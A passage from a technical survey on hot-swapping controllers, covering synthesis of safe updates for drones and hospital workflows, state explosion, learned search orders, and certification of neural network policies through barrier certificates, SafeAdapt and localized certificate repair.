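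Dynamic controller update lies between the two, because its controller is ready for a swap at any moment but the state mapping sets its starting state based on the old controller's state.

### How hard the general problem is

*Live Synthesis* proves that both kinds of update are 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the two formulas, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in single exponential time. An algorithm that took 2^(2^n) steps for a formula of length n would need about four billion steps at length 5 and about eighteen quintillion at length 6.

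Ordinary synthesis from LTL formulas is just as hard as live synthesis, so the old system's unfinished obligations do not increase the worst-case complexity. Live synthesis is at least as hard because ordinary synthesis is the special case with an empty old specification. To show that it is no harder, Finkbeiner and colleagues build a single game much like Nahabedian's three-phase model. In the first part of the game, the environment controls the old system and the moment of the swap, so it can create any obligation that the old system could leave unfinished. The combined formula is longer than the originals only by a constant factor.

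Engineers who already have a candidate for the new system can check it instead of synthesising one. Checking is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can do it using memory polynomial in the length of the formulas.

The worst case applies to arbitrary formulas, and engineers can often avoid it. If a fluent Pending turns on when a parcel becomes available and off when the drone delivers it, the delivery requirement becomes □◇¬Pending, a recurring goal that the polynomial GR(1) algorithm accepts. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues) presents a very efficient way to translate another restricted class of formulas, called "syntactic obligations", into small automata. The term is unrelated to unfinished tasks. The class excludes the delivery requirement, which recurs forever, but includes an update that combines safety rules with a list of leftover deliveries.

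### Which updates work at any moment

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested their method on 21 pairs of old and new specifications. Nine pairs describe robots that visit or patrol a set of locations. The other twelve come from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools, and include the satellite. For each pair, they checked whether a universal update exists and counted the states of the obligation monitor from which a finite-trace update is possible.

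A universal update exists for 17 of the 21 pairs, including all nine robot missions. The other four can be updated only from some of the monitor's states.

| Update | Monitor states | States from which the update is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter that grants only on request, from two clients to three | 11 | 6 |
| Arbiter for two clients, from granting in turn to granting only on request | 4 | 2 |
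| Protocol receiver, from size 1 to size 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Protocol receiver, from size 2 to size 3 | 9 | 3 |

An arbiter controls several clients' access to a shared resource, and the receiver belongs to a simple protocol for sending data over an unreliable line. The arbiter updates fail because a requirement from the old specification contradicts a rule in the new one. If a client made a request before the swap, the old specification requires the new arbiter to grant it. But the new specification applies only from the swap onwards, so it does not count the earlier request and prohibits the grant as unrequested. Updates to an arbiter that merely gives one client priority succeed from every state, because that specification does not prohibit unrequested grants.

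This contradiction comes from how LiveLTL treats the past. In dynamic controller update, by contrast, fluents keep their values across the swap. A fluent that a request turns on and a grant turns off would still be on after the swap, so the new rules could detect the pending request.

Synthesis took little longer with the old duties than without them. Including them raised the time from 16.26 to 17.23 seconds for the satellite's extension from one station to two, and added no more than 0.12 seconds to any other universal update. The specifications were small, however, and the robot missions were easy because the old and new versions did not conflict. A robot that had to refuel within two steps of a request could still do so after the swap.

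### Two no-fly zones

Zudaire and colleagues give an example in which the rules conflict. A patrol drone flies over a grid of six cells. Cells 0, 2 and 4 form the left column from top to bottom, and cells 1, 3 and 5 the right. The old mission is to visit cells 0 and 4 repeatedly and stay out of the right column, so that people and other vehicles can work there. The new mission is to visit cells 3 and 5 repeatedly and stay out of the left column.

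The default transition requirement is that at least one of the two missions' rules must be in force at every moment. Under this requirement, the update has no solution.

| Rules in force | Cells the drone may occupy |
|---|---|
| Old only | 0, 2, 4 |
| Old and new | None |
| Neither | None (the default requirement forbids this gap) |
| New only | 1, 3, 5 |

The drone starts in the first row and has to reach the last. Because startNew and stopOld are separate events, it must pass through one of the two middle rows, and neither permits any position. Issuing both signals at the same instant would not help, because the drone would still be in the left column when the new rules took effect.

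The answer depends on how the engineers define "at a cell". In the delivery mission that Zudaire and colleagues use elsewhere, the fluent for a cell turns off when the controller commands the next flight, and the fluent for the next cell turns on only at arrival. If the patrol's fluents worked this way, the drone would count as being in no cell while it flew from cell 4 to cell 5. The controller could issue both signals in mid-flight without breaking a rule, and the synthesis would find a solution. But the drone would still cross from one no-fly zone into the other, and the people on the ground would be no safer. For the contradiction to show up in the model, the drone has to count as being in a cell until it arrives in the next.

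LiveLTL would not solve this problem either. The old mission requires the agent to keep visiting cells 0 and 4 forever, so at least one visit is still outstanding at any swap, and the new rules forbid it from the first step. The sensible choice here is to drop the old liveness requirements, as Zudaire and colleagues do by default.

An update becomes possible if the engineers drop the transition requirement. The drone may then do anything between stopOld and startNew, as long as it eventually signals startNew. For example, it could fly to cell 1, where people may still be working, circle there and return to the left column any number of times.

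Zudaire and colleagues instead allow a gap but restrict what the drone may do during it:

□(OldStopped → ((At.4 ∨ At.5) W NewStarted))

After the old rules end, the drone must stay in the two bottom cells until the new rules begin. If it is in cell 0 at the hot swap, the new controller still avoids the old no-fly zone and flies the drone down the left column to cell 4. There it signals stopOld, then flies the drone to cell 5, signals startNew and begins the new patrol. Zudaire and colleagues later flew this patrol update with a real drone.

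The proof for this update covers only the drone's position, because no formula in the specification refers to the workers. Workers in cell 5 are safe only if they leave before the drone crosses. The engineers could add an uncontrolled event for the report that the cell is clear and permit stopOld only after that event. The update would then be unrealizable unless they also assumed that the report eventually comes.

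### Test results in the hospital

In the medication procedure that Nahabedian and colleagues updated, the agent must do something during the change that neither set of rules provides for. The new regulation forbids prescribing while test results are waiting, but the old procedure kept no record of them. The safe course during the change is therefore for a doctor to examine any waiting results for every current patient. The old procedure has no step for examining results, and the new one allows this only after the system has recorded their arrival.

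Nahabedian and colleagues therefore write a transition requirement with a gap in which only one activity is possible:

□(stopOld → (nothing but examining results happens W (resultsExamined ∧ startNew)))

After the old rules end, the workflow software disables every activity except examining results, and the new rules begin only once a doctor has examined them. The software cannot make a doctor do this, so the guarantee that the change eventually completes depends on an assumption in the environment model that staff always choose one of the enabled activities.

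Nahabedian and colleagues also ran the synthesis with weaker transition requirements. With no transition requirement, it still produced a workflow that met the specification. In one run of that workflow, the software drops the old rules for a patient whose treatment has not started, a nurse gives the patient medicine without a signed prescription from a doctor, and the new rules begin only after that. With the default requirement, the patient changes to the new rules as soon as those rules are consistent with the patient's history. This prevents treatment without a signed prescription but does not exclude the unexamined results.

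A transition requirement can also be too strict. If the new rules may begin only for patients who have never had a prescription, the update has no solution, because no later event can undo a prescription.

### Choosing the transition requirement

The right requirement depends on facts that no algorithm can derive from the old and new rules. In another example from Nahabedian and colleagues, a computer repair shop introduces a rule that a supervisor must approve each budget before it goes to the customer. Some customers already have budgets that no supervisor has seen. Under the default requirement, the old rules still apply to these customers for the time being. Nahabedian and colleagues also model an alternative in which the shop sends each such budget to the supervisor if repairs have not begun, and contacts the customer to apologise if the supervisor rejects it. Both versions are provably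 correct, and the choice between them is a business decision.

Even a carefully written requirement can miss a case. Nahabedian and colleagues also describe a hospital that asks outside experts to assess its doctors. The experts used to work without pay, but the new process pays them. Under the default requirement, the hospital could end up paying experts who had agreed to work for nothing. Nahabedian and colleagues add a rule that the hospital must not pay an expert whose review arrived before the new rules began. This rule does not cover experts who had agreed to work for nothing but had not yet sent their reviews. The hospital may still pay them, even though the synthesis would return a controller with a valid proof.

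Engineers get a warning when a requirement is too strict but not when it is too weak, so they have to look for weak requirements in the new controller's behaviour. Nahabedian and colleagues make this easier by hiding the software's internal steps and merging states that then behave alike. For the hospital workflow without a transition requirement, this reduces 18,667 states to 54, few enough for a doctor or nurse to go through by hand.

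## How has synthesised replacement performed, and how large a system can it handle?

Researchers have used synthesis to change the missions of real and simulated drones mid-flight and to compute updates for hospital and office workflows. Each drone update took less than 40 seconds to compute on a laptop, and the largest workflow controller had 52,652 states. Larger systems are difficult because each part added to the model multiplies the number of states.

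### Changing a drone's mission in flight

Zudaire and colleagues tested four mission changes, two with a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a simple quadcopter, and two with simulated aircraft. Each drone began its old mission under a synthesised controller. The researchers then specified a new mission, and a laptop with 12 GB of memory computed the update and sent it to a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that ran the controller. The locations in the table are square cells of the map, with sides of 10 to 60 metres where the researchers report the size.

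| Old mission → new mission | Aircraft | Locations | Time for the old controller | Time for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol → patrol elsewhere | Real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Map an area → map half of it | Simulated plane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Fire lookout → closer inspection | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |
| High patrol → low search for a person | Real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |

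The first test was a larger version of the patrol with two contradictory no-fly zones. Between the stopOld and startNew signals, the transition requirement let the drone fly anywhere except over certain obstacles. The new controller signalled stopOld while the drone was still inside the new no-fly zone, and signalled startNew much later, when the drone had left it. Neither no-fly zone was in force in the meantime. The transition requirement allowed this, so engineers who wanted a shorter gap would have had to specify one.

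In the second test, the plane was mapping an area by visiting every location in it, and the researchers assumed its battery was draining too fast to finish. They halved the area so that the plane could cover at least one connected region completely. The update replaced the onboard code that recognised the old area with code for the new one. A transition requirement prevented the controller from making this replacement while it was waiting for an answer from the old code.

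The fire lookout had the most complicated changeover. The quadcopter was flying between two distant areas and turning on the spot at each so that someone watching its camera could look for fire. Its new mission was to inspect a third area closely. The hot swap came while the quadcopter was flying to a location. The new controller signalled stopOld immediately, but the transition requirement did not allow startNew until the quadcopter had reset its list of locations, which it could not do while moving. The controller therefore waited for the quadcopter to arrive, then reset the list and signalled startNew, followed by reconfig. Between these two signals it also made the quadcopter spin once, which served no purpose but was not forbidden by any rule.

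The fourth test was the search for a missing person in a red jacket. The old mission required the drone to fly high and the new one required it to fly low, so the transition requirement allowed a gap in which the controller could only issue commands to change height. The drone then patrolled the same locations at low altitude, while new software checked each one for red objects.

No update needed more than 55 MB of memory, but computing each one took about 4 to 120 times as long as computing the original controller. The delay did little harm because the drone could continue its old mission in the meantime. It would matter more if the old mission had become dangerous.

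These tests show that the method can work on real hardware, but the evidence is limited. Zudaire and colleagues checked informally that each drone behaved as they had intended. A single flight tests only one moment for the hot swap, whereas the proof covers all of them. Each test involved one aircraft, and the researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other vehicles and set-ups. They treated reconfiguration as instantaneous and wrote the models and rules themselves, using a tool to generate the parts describing the map. The proof assumes that the drone reaches the locations it is sent to, which in practice depends on the autopilot. Every controller they replaced had itself been synthesised, so the tests provide no evidence about replacing a neural network.

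### The size of workflow updates

Nahabedian and colleagues applied the original method to seven case studies in 2016. For a thesis, Nahabedian had also taken case studies from earlier research on dynamic updates to compare the results. These cases help show that the method is general, since other researchers had posed the problems with their own techniques in mind.

Nahabedian and colleagues give the sizes of the controllers in their business-process study. They updated the hospital's medication procedure and three other processes, taken from a collection of business-process models and altered by hand to produce an old and a new version. They ran the synthesis ten times with different transition requirements. In the table, a rule is one dependency between two activities, and the last column gives the size after hiding internal steps and merging equivalent states.

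| Process | Activities | Rules | States in the update controller | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medication | 6 | 13 | 9,817 to 18,667 | 34 to 54 |
| Assessment of doctors | 10 | 25 | 22,448 to 27,512 | 39 to 42 |
| Insurance claims | 11 | 25 | 14,233 to 15,484 | 48 to 51 |
| Computer repair | 18 | 26 | 43,307 to 52,652 | 59 to 63 |

An update controller can be much larger than the two controllers it connects. In the hospital example, the old controller has 188 states and the new one 2,291, but the smallest update controller has 9,817. The transition requirement also affects the size. In the computer repair shop example, requiring special treatment for customers whose budgets no supervisor had approved added 9,345 states.

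The number of activities is a poor guide to the size of the update controllers. The insurance process has one more activity than the assessment of doctors and the same number of rules, but its update controllers are smaller. Their size depends on how many combinations of circumstances the rules leave possible. Nahabedian and colleagues computed these updates but did not try them in a working organisation, so the study is evidence about size and expressiveness, not about use.

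### Why the number of states multiplies

Engineers usually describe a large system as a set of small parts that run side by side. A state of the whole system has to specify the state of every part, so the number of possible states is the product of the number of states in each part. The cart from earlier sections has eight states. Two independent carts have 8 × 8 = 64 states, three have 512, and ten have 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, a growth called state explosion.

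The three events that follow the hot swap multiply the number of states by eight, as they did for the single cart. Ten carts therefore have about 8.6 billion states before any rules are taken into account. Since the fastest algorithms take time proportional to the size of the model, adding an eleventh cart would make the computation take at least eight times as long.

Parts often share events, and a shared event can happen only when every part that shares it is ready, which rules out some combinations. In the workflow models of Nahabedian and colleagues, each activity is a part with two states, enabled and disabled. Another part, with three states, makes the software and the staff take turns. This gives 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations for the hospital's six activities and 3 × 2¹⁸ = 786,432 for the repair shop's eighteen.

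The rules add to this because the controller must remember some of the past. Nahabedian and colleagues use three yes-or-no facts for each activity: whether somebody has carried it out, whether it is still required, and whether it is currently part of the process. These facts can multiply the number of combinations by eight for each activity, so the upper limit for the hospital is 192 × 8⁶, or about 50 million. The new hospital controller has only 2,291 states because most of these combinations cannot occur or the controller avoids them. An algorithm that builds the whole model before looking for a controller may still have to process many states that the controller will never visit.

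### Keeping the map out of the model

A single drone's position adds only one state per location, so a map with 163 locations gives 163 possible positions. State explosion occurs in a mapping mission because the state must also record which locations the drone has already visited. With one yes-or-no fact for each of 1,251 locations, there are 2¹²⁵¹ combinations, a number with 377 digits.

Zudaire and colleagues avoid this with iterator-based planning. An iterator is a piece of code that returns the locations one at a time. The controller uses it to check whether there is another location, then uses a second piece of code to check whether that location is in the area to be mapped. If it is, the controller sends the drone there. The model contains only these checks and their possible results, so it stays the same size however large the map is. Zudaire and colleagues say the technique makes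 missions with hundreds of thousands of locations tractable.

The mapping and fire missions used the iterator, while the other two missions listed every location explicitly. This is why an update with 1,251 locations took 1.8 seconds and one with 48 locations took 15 seconds. The fire mission was still the slowest, probably because its update involved more onboard functions and transition rules.

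This saving adds two assumptions to the proof: that the iterator leaves out no location and that the second piece of code recognises the area correctly. The technique is best suited to missions that treat all locations similarly. It would help less with ten carts that can get in each other's way, because the combinations of their positions matter.

### Searching only part of the model

A controller often keeps the system in a small part of its model, so a synthesis algorithm could save a lot of work by building only that part. *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis* (Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues, 2022) builds on an algorithm by Ciolek and colleagues that does this, called on-the-fly directed controller synthesis. The algorithm starts from the initial state and adds one transition at a time. After each addition, it classifies the states found so far as winning,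 losing or undecided, and it stops once it has classified the initial state as winning or losing.

The algorithm labels a state as winning only if the controller could succeed even if every arrow not yet examined led to a losing state. It labels a state as losing only if the controller would fail even if every unexamined arrow led to a winning state.

Suppose the cart starts empty at A, must avoid C when loaded, and has to keep delivering parcels to B. If the search happens to follow the pick-up, the moves to D and B, the put-down, and the moves back through C to A, it finds a loop after six arrows. Every state in the loop is winning because the loop includes a delivery and no uncontrolled event can force the cart out of it. The algorithm can then return a controller without examining the cart's other moves. With a worse search order, it would have examined more arrows first.

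The requirement in this work is weaker than the recurring goals of the drone missions. The controller must avoid unsafe states and deadlocks and always keep a goal state reachable. It does not have to ensure that the system reaches one, so an uncooperative environment may be able to prevent it from ever doing so.

### Learning where to search

The speed of directed synthesis depends on which arrow the algorithm examines next. Ciolek and colleagues designed rules for this choice by hand, while Delgado and colleagues trained a small neural network to make it, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). The network received a reward of −1 for every arrow examined, so it learned to finish the search with as few as possible.

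Training requires solving the same problem many times, so the network could not be trained on the large target problems. Instead, it was trained on a small version of each problem. Of 100 copies saved during training, the one that solved the greatest number of larger versions was kept. So that it could transfer to these larger versions, the network was given only general information about each transition, such as whether its event is controlled and whether it leads to a goal state.

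A badly trained network cannot make the resulting controller unsafe, because the network only chooses the order of the search and the algorithm classifies states by the same exact rules in any order. Even if every choice is poor, the algorithm eventually examines the whole model and reaches the correct result. In practice, it may run out of time or memory first and produce no controller. Delgado and colleagues decided against using reinforcement learning for the controller itself because it cannot fully guarantee that the controller will meet its requirements.

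Delgado and colleagues tested the method on six families of problems, which grow in both the number of parts and the number of states per part. With ten minutes per problem, the learned search solved 695 problems on average, compared with 586 for the best handmade rule and 311 for a random order. The learned search solved 159 problems in a family about processing bids, where the handmade rule solved 47, but it lost by 89 to 137 on the dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers around a table compete for shared forks. Delgado and colleagues think the network did badly there because it could not tell identical parts apart. When they did not choose the network by its results on larger problems, the average fell to 583, slightly below the handmade rule.

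In *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis*, Ubukata, Mu and colleagues (2025) gave the network more information, in the form of a graph of the part of the model already explored. Each method could examine at most 5,000 arrows per problem. Over five families, the graph version solved 444 problems on average, the handmade rule 432, and the method of Delgado and colleagues 247. Most of the improvement over Delgado and colleagues' method came from a production-line family, where the graph version solved 221 problems and theirs solved 45. But that comparison used only 100 training runs, and after much longer training Delgado and colleagues had solved all 225 problems in the family. The graph version also ran out of memory on a sixth family.

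A further weakness is that a learned search may work well only on problems similar in size to those it was trained on. In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 networks on six small versions of an air traffic problem, in which the controller must prevent collisions between planes waiting to land. They then tested the networks on 225 versions with up to 15 planes and 15 altitude levels. Each network succeeded mainly around its own training size. Combining the choices of several networks solved more problems than any single network, and most of the gain came from adding the second. The combination may still be too slow when a new controller must be ready by a strict deadline, and Ubukata and colleagues suggest running a simple, safe controller in the meantime. They also mention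 dividing the synthesis problem into parts, an approach that other researchers extended in 2025 to GR(1), the class of formulas that the recurring drone missions use.

These experiments all tested ordinary synthesis problems, not updates. *The Modal Transition System Analyser*, a web page by LaFHIS, the Buenos Aires laboratory that develops the synthesis tool behind much of this work, lists directed synthesis and dynamic updates as separate projects. Combining them should help, but less than the figures above might suggest. Because the hot swap is uncontrolled, a directed search would have to find a safe continuation from every state of the old controller, and could save work only on what happens after the swap.

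## Can a new neural network policy be certified before it takes over?

Engineers can sometimes certify a neural network policy before it takes over, but only for small problems and only if they know a lot about the environment. Most of these proofs also assume that the agent starts in one of a fixed set of states, but it may be outside that set when the new policy takes over.

### Why a trained network does not fit the synthesis method

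Dynamic controller update produces the new controller and its proof together. Training a neural network policy, often by reinforcement learning in a simulation, gives no assurance about situations that seldom came up in training, so the proof has to be produced separately.

A network also has no short list of states for an algorithm to work through. If a network steering the cart from earlier sections received only the cart's position and whether it was loaded, there would be eight possible inputs. Engineers could run the network on all eight, write down the actions and treat the table as an explicit controller. Most networks receive far more varied input. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has 7,399 digits.

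Networks without memory are easier to hot-swap than networks with memory because their next action depends only on their current input. The swap needs no state mapping, and safety depends only on the state of the environment when the new network takes over.

### Hidden memory

At each step, a recurrent network computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the latest observation. Agents need this kind of memory when their observations don't show everything that matters. If the cart had no load sensor, a recurrent network could still deliver parcels as long as its hidden state recorded each pick-up.

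A new recurrent network needs an initial hidden state. Copying the old network's state does not help, because separately trained networks encode the past differently. A state of all zeros holds no record of the past, so if the swap happens while the cart is at D with a parcel, the new network may act as if the cart were empty and drive to A. Engineers could run the new network alongside the old one before the swap, on the same observations. Its hidden state would then reflect the recent past, but the old policy would have chosen all the actions in that past, and the new network's training may have included nothing similar.

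To verify a recurrent policy, engineers need to know which hidden states can occur. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained policies to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, recorded which hidden states occurred at which positions, and used these records to train a classifier to recognise plausible combinations of position and hidden state. They then drew hidden states at random, discarded those the classifier rejected, and counted how many of the rest led the policy to an action that ends in a collision.

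| Grid | Numbers in the hidden state | Collisions, any hidden state | Collisions, plausible hidden states | Time for an exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 216 s |
| 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1,051 s |
| 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | No result after 45 minutes |

Most hidden states drawn at random could never occur in practice, so without the classifier the estimate for the smallest grid was about 17 times too high. With the classifier, each estimate took less than a tenth of a second. On the 4×4 grid, the estimate is within one percentage point of the true collision rate with 99% confidence, but this does not prove that the policy never collides. The estimate also does not cover the hot swap. Training probably never produced a blank memory in the middle of a journey, so the classifier would be likely to discard that combination.

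Engineers could also round the hidden state, which would turn the network into a finite machine and make the synthesis method, including its state mapping, applicable again. However, Marzari and Marchesini point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Twelve numbers rounded to ten levels each give a trillion states. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method that instead bounds the hidden state from one step to the next while the network interacts with an uncertain environment. Verifying transformers, the type of network behind language models, is still an open problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that transformers draw on histories of varying length and that their internal operations violate the assumptions of existing tools.

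### Verifying the network together with its environment

Most verification tools check a single decision. The engineer specifies a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings compatible with an obstacle straight ahead, and a forbidden output, such as "forward". The tool tries to prove that no input in the set produces the forbidden output.

A common technique for this, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. The resulting range always contains the true output but can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the same input, which is between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5 for each half. Further splitting makes the result more precise, but the number of pieces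 can grow exponentially. According to Marzari and colleagues, the exact problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

A policy can pass this check at every step and still break a rule later, because small errors accumulate over a long run. A proof about whole runs has to include the environment. A cart driving towards a wall illustrates the two main ways to construct one. At each step, its policy moves it half the distance to a point 2 metres from the wall, so a cart x metres from the wall moves to 1 + x/2 metres from it. The cart starts between 3 and 10 metres from the wall and is unsafe within 1 metre of it.

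Reachability analysis computes the set of states the system can be in after each step. After one step, the cart is between 2.5 and 6 metres from the wall. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the tools enlarge them to simple shapes, for example by rounding outwards to whole metres. This gives a set of 2 to 6 metres, and the next step gives 2 to 4 metres. The new set lies inside the previous one, so all later sets do too, and the cart never comes within 1 metre of the wall. If a set had overlapped the unsafe region, the analysis would have been inconclusive, because the rounding might have caused the overlap.

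A barrier certificate avoids following the run step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the state that follows x under the policy and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

For the cart, B(x) = 2 − x works. It lies between −8 and −1 in the starting states and is at least 1 in the unsafe ones. After one step, its value is 2 − (1 + x/2) = (2 − x)/2, half its previous value, so the third condition holds with λ = ½. If B starts at or below zero, it therefore never becomes positive, so the cart never reaches an unsafe state.

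This argument requires only that B(x) ≤ 0 at the start, so the proof covers a hot swap from any such state, even one that was not a planned starting state. The cart's new policy could take over at 2.5 metres. At 1.5 metres, B is 0.5 and the certificate gives no guarantee, although this policy would back away from the wall. To permit a swap at any moment, engineers would have to show that B(x) ≤ 0 in every state the old policy can reach. If the new network has a memory, x must also include its hidden state.

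Unlike dynamic controller update, the certificate also provides no way to reach a covered state from an uncovered one.

### How large a network can be verified?

Published tests of this kind use small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of neural certificates for control systems, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another set, on the stability of network controllers, uses networks with 275 parameters. The competition also includes image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but their inputs effectively vary in only five dimensions.

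Closed-loop analysis is difficult even when the network is small. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entrant could certify the whole starting region in the docking task of a 2025 competition on neural network control, in which a vehicle has to approach a docking point safely. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and producing a correct and useful abstraction of the environment as current challenges.

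Barrier certificates have similar problems. Researchers often represent B with a second neural network, train it on sample states, and then use a solver to check the three conditions everywhere. If the solver finds a counterexample, they train again. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for learning such a certificate together with a controller assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

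Two other papers from 2026 build the check into the training. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), training minimises a quantity that accounts for whole sets of states. When that quantity reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check. The method runs in polynomial time and outperformed earlier ones on most benchmarks, particularly those with many dimensions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together for systems with random disturbances. In all four test systems, the controller provably reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with a probability of at least 95%. This comes closest to synthesis, because training produces both the policy and its proof. But the method still has far to go, since the paper presents cases with three to five dimensions as an advance.

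### Restricting the update

Engineers could retrain a certified network and verify it again, but if it failed they would have to start over. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the training so that every network the training produces is safe. The method starts with a policy that performs one task safely and has to learn a second. Ordinary retraining often destroys what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

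In the first of SafeAdapt's three steps, engineers write a rule that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. They don't need to know the exact probabilities. In the game Frozen Lake, for example, the agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, and moving into a hole is unsafe. A program then lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. The list includes risky states that the old policy never visits, because the retrained policy may visit them.

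In the second step, an algorithm finds a range around each of the network's weights such that any network whose weights all lie within their ranges is safe. The ranges form a box with one dimension per weight, and the algorithm makes this box as large as it can. The algorithm uses interval bound propagation, with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs.

To test whether a network is safe in a risky state, the algorithm adds up the probabilities the network assigns to the safe actions. If there are M safe actions, the total must exceed M/(M + 1). The most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), because the largest of M numbers is at least as large as their average. All the unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1), so the network's most probable action is safe.

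The threshold is necessary because a higher total probability for the safe actions does not always make the policy safer. Suppose a state has two safe actions with probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and one unsafe action with probability 0.40. The most probable action is safe. If training changes these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total for the safe actions rises from 0.60 to 0.61, still below the threshold of two thirds, but the most probable action is now the unsafe one.

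In the third step, the network trains on the new task with any method that adjusts the weights gradually. After each adjustment, the program resets any weight outside its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. For example, if a weight's range is 0.75 to 0.85 and training raises it to 0.88, the program sets it to 0.85.

Anisimov and colleagues prove that the network then chooses a safe action in every risky state of the old task, at every point in the training. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

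1. There are finitely many states and actions, so the list of risky states can be complete.
2. Every risky state has at least one safe action.
3. The old policy passes the probability test in every risky state. Otherwise, there is no box.
4. The agent always takes its most probable action and never picks one at random.

This proof covers the hot swap because it applies to each decision separately and the networks have no memory, so it doesn't matter which network in the box made the previous decision. Engineers could install a new version after every training step, in any state of the old task that is not already unsafe.

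The proof is limited to the old task's rules, and the network learns to avoid the new task's hazards from the reward alone. In Frozen Lake, the holes are in different places in the second task and the network's input includes a marker for the current task, so the theorem covers how the network would behave if it returned to the first task. SafeAdapt could not have helped the cart's owners ban loaded carts from the corridor, because the old policy drives loaded carts through it. If the owners had labelled this as unsafe, the old policy would have failed the third assumption.

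Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on a 4×4 Frozen Lake grid and on Poisoned Apple, a 5×5 grid where the agent collects good apples and has to avoid poisoned ones. They compared it with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises but does not forbid changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Game | Method | Old task: risky states with a safe choice | Old task: runs without a violation | New task: reward |
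|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt learned the new tasks as well as unrestricted retraining did. The Poisoned Apple results also show why testing complete runs is not enough. Networks trained with the other two methods never collected a poisoned apple in the old task, even though on average they would have made an unsafe choice in 7% of the risky states, because their routes didn't pass through those states. A network that took over mid-run might start in one of them.

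On Frozen Lake grids of up to 8×8 squares, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old task but did slightly worse on the new task at the largest size. The method may work less well for larger and deeper networks, because interval bounds loosen with each layer, which shrinks the box. The box is also not guaranteed to contain a network that performs the new task well. The labels cover only one step, so the second assumption has to exclude states where an unsafe outcome is already unavoidable. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a synthesised shield, which would allow rules that cover several steps.

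### Repairing the certificate

A policy's surroundings can change after it has been certified, for example when a new obstacle appears in a mine where a robot repeats the same inspection. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the policy and its barrier certificate only in a box around the obstacle. By default, the box extends past the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so if the obstacle lies between 2 and 3 on some axis, the box reaches from 0 to 5. The repair program makes up to three attempts to repair the policy and certificate inside the box, while the old ones remain in use outside it.

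1. It takes a policy and certificate that are already valid elsewhere and changes only the last layer of the certificate's network. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.
2. If that fails, it also adjusts the policy.
3. If that fails too, it retrains both inside the box.

The program checks the certificate's conditions only at grid points, but it requires them to hold with a margin large enough to make up for any change in the certificate's value between those points. The conditions therefore hold everywhere in the box.

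Even if the old and new certificates are each valid on their own side of the box's edge, the certificate value could jump from below zero to above zero as the system crosses. Lv and colleagues therefore apply the third barrier condition to crossings as well, so whenever the system enters or leaves the box, the value afterwards must be at most λ times the value before.

They tested the method on four small control problems and introduced five obstacles one after another in each. The table gives times in seconds. "Full retraining" means training a new policy and certificate for the whole state space after the first obstacle appeared.

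| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | Failed within 7,200 | 932 | 86 |

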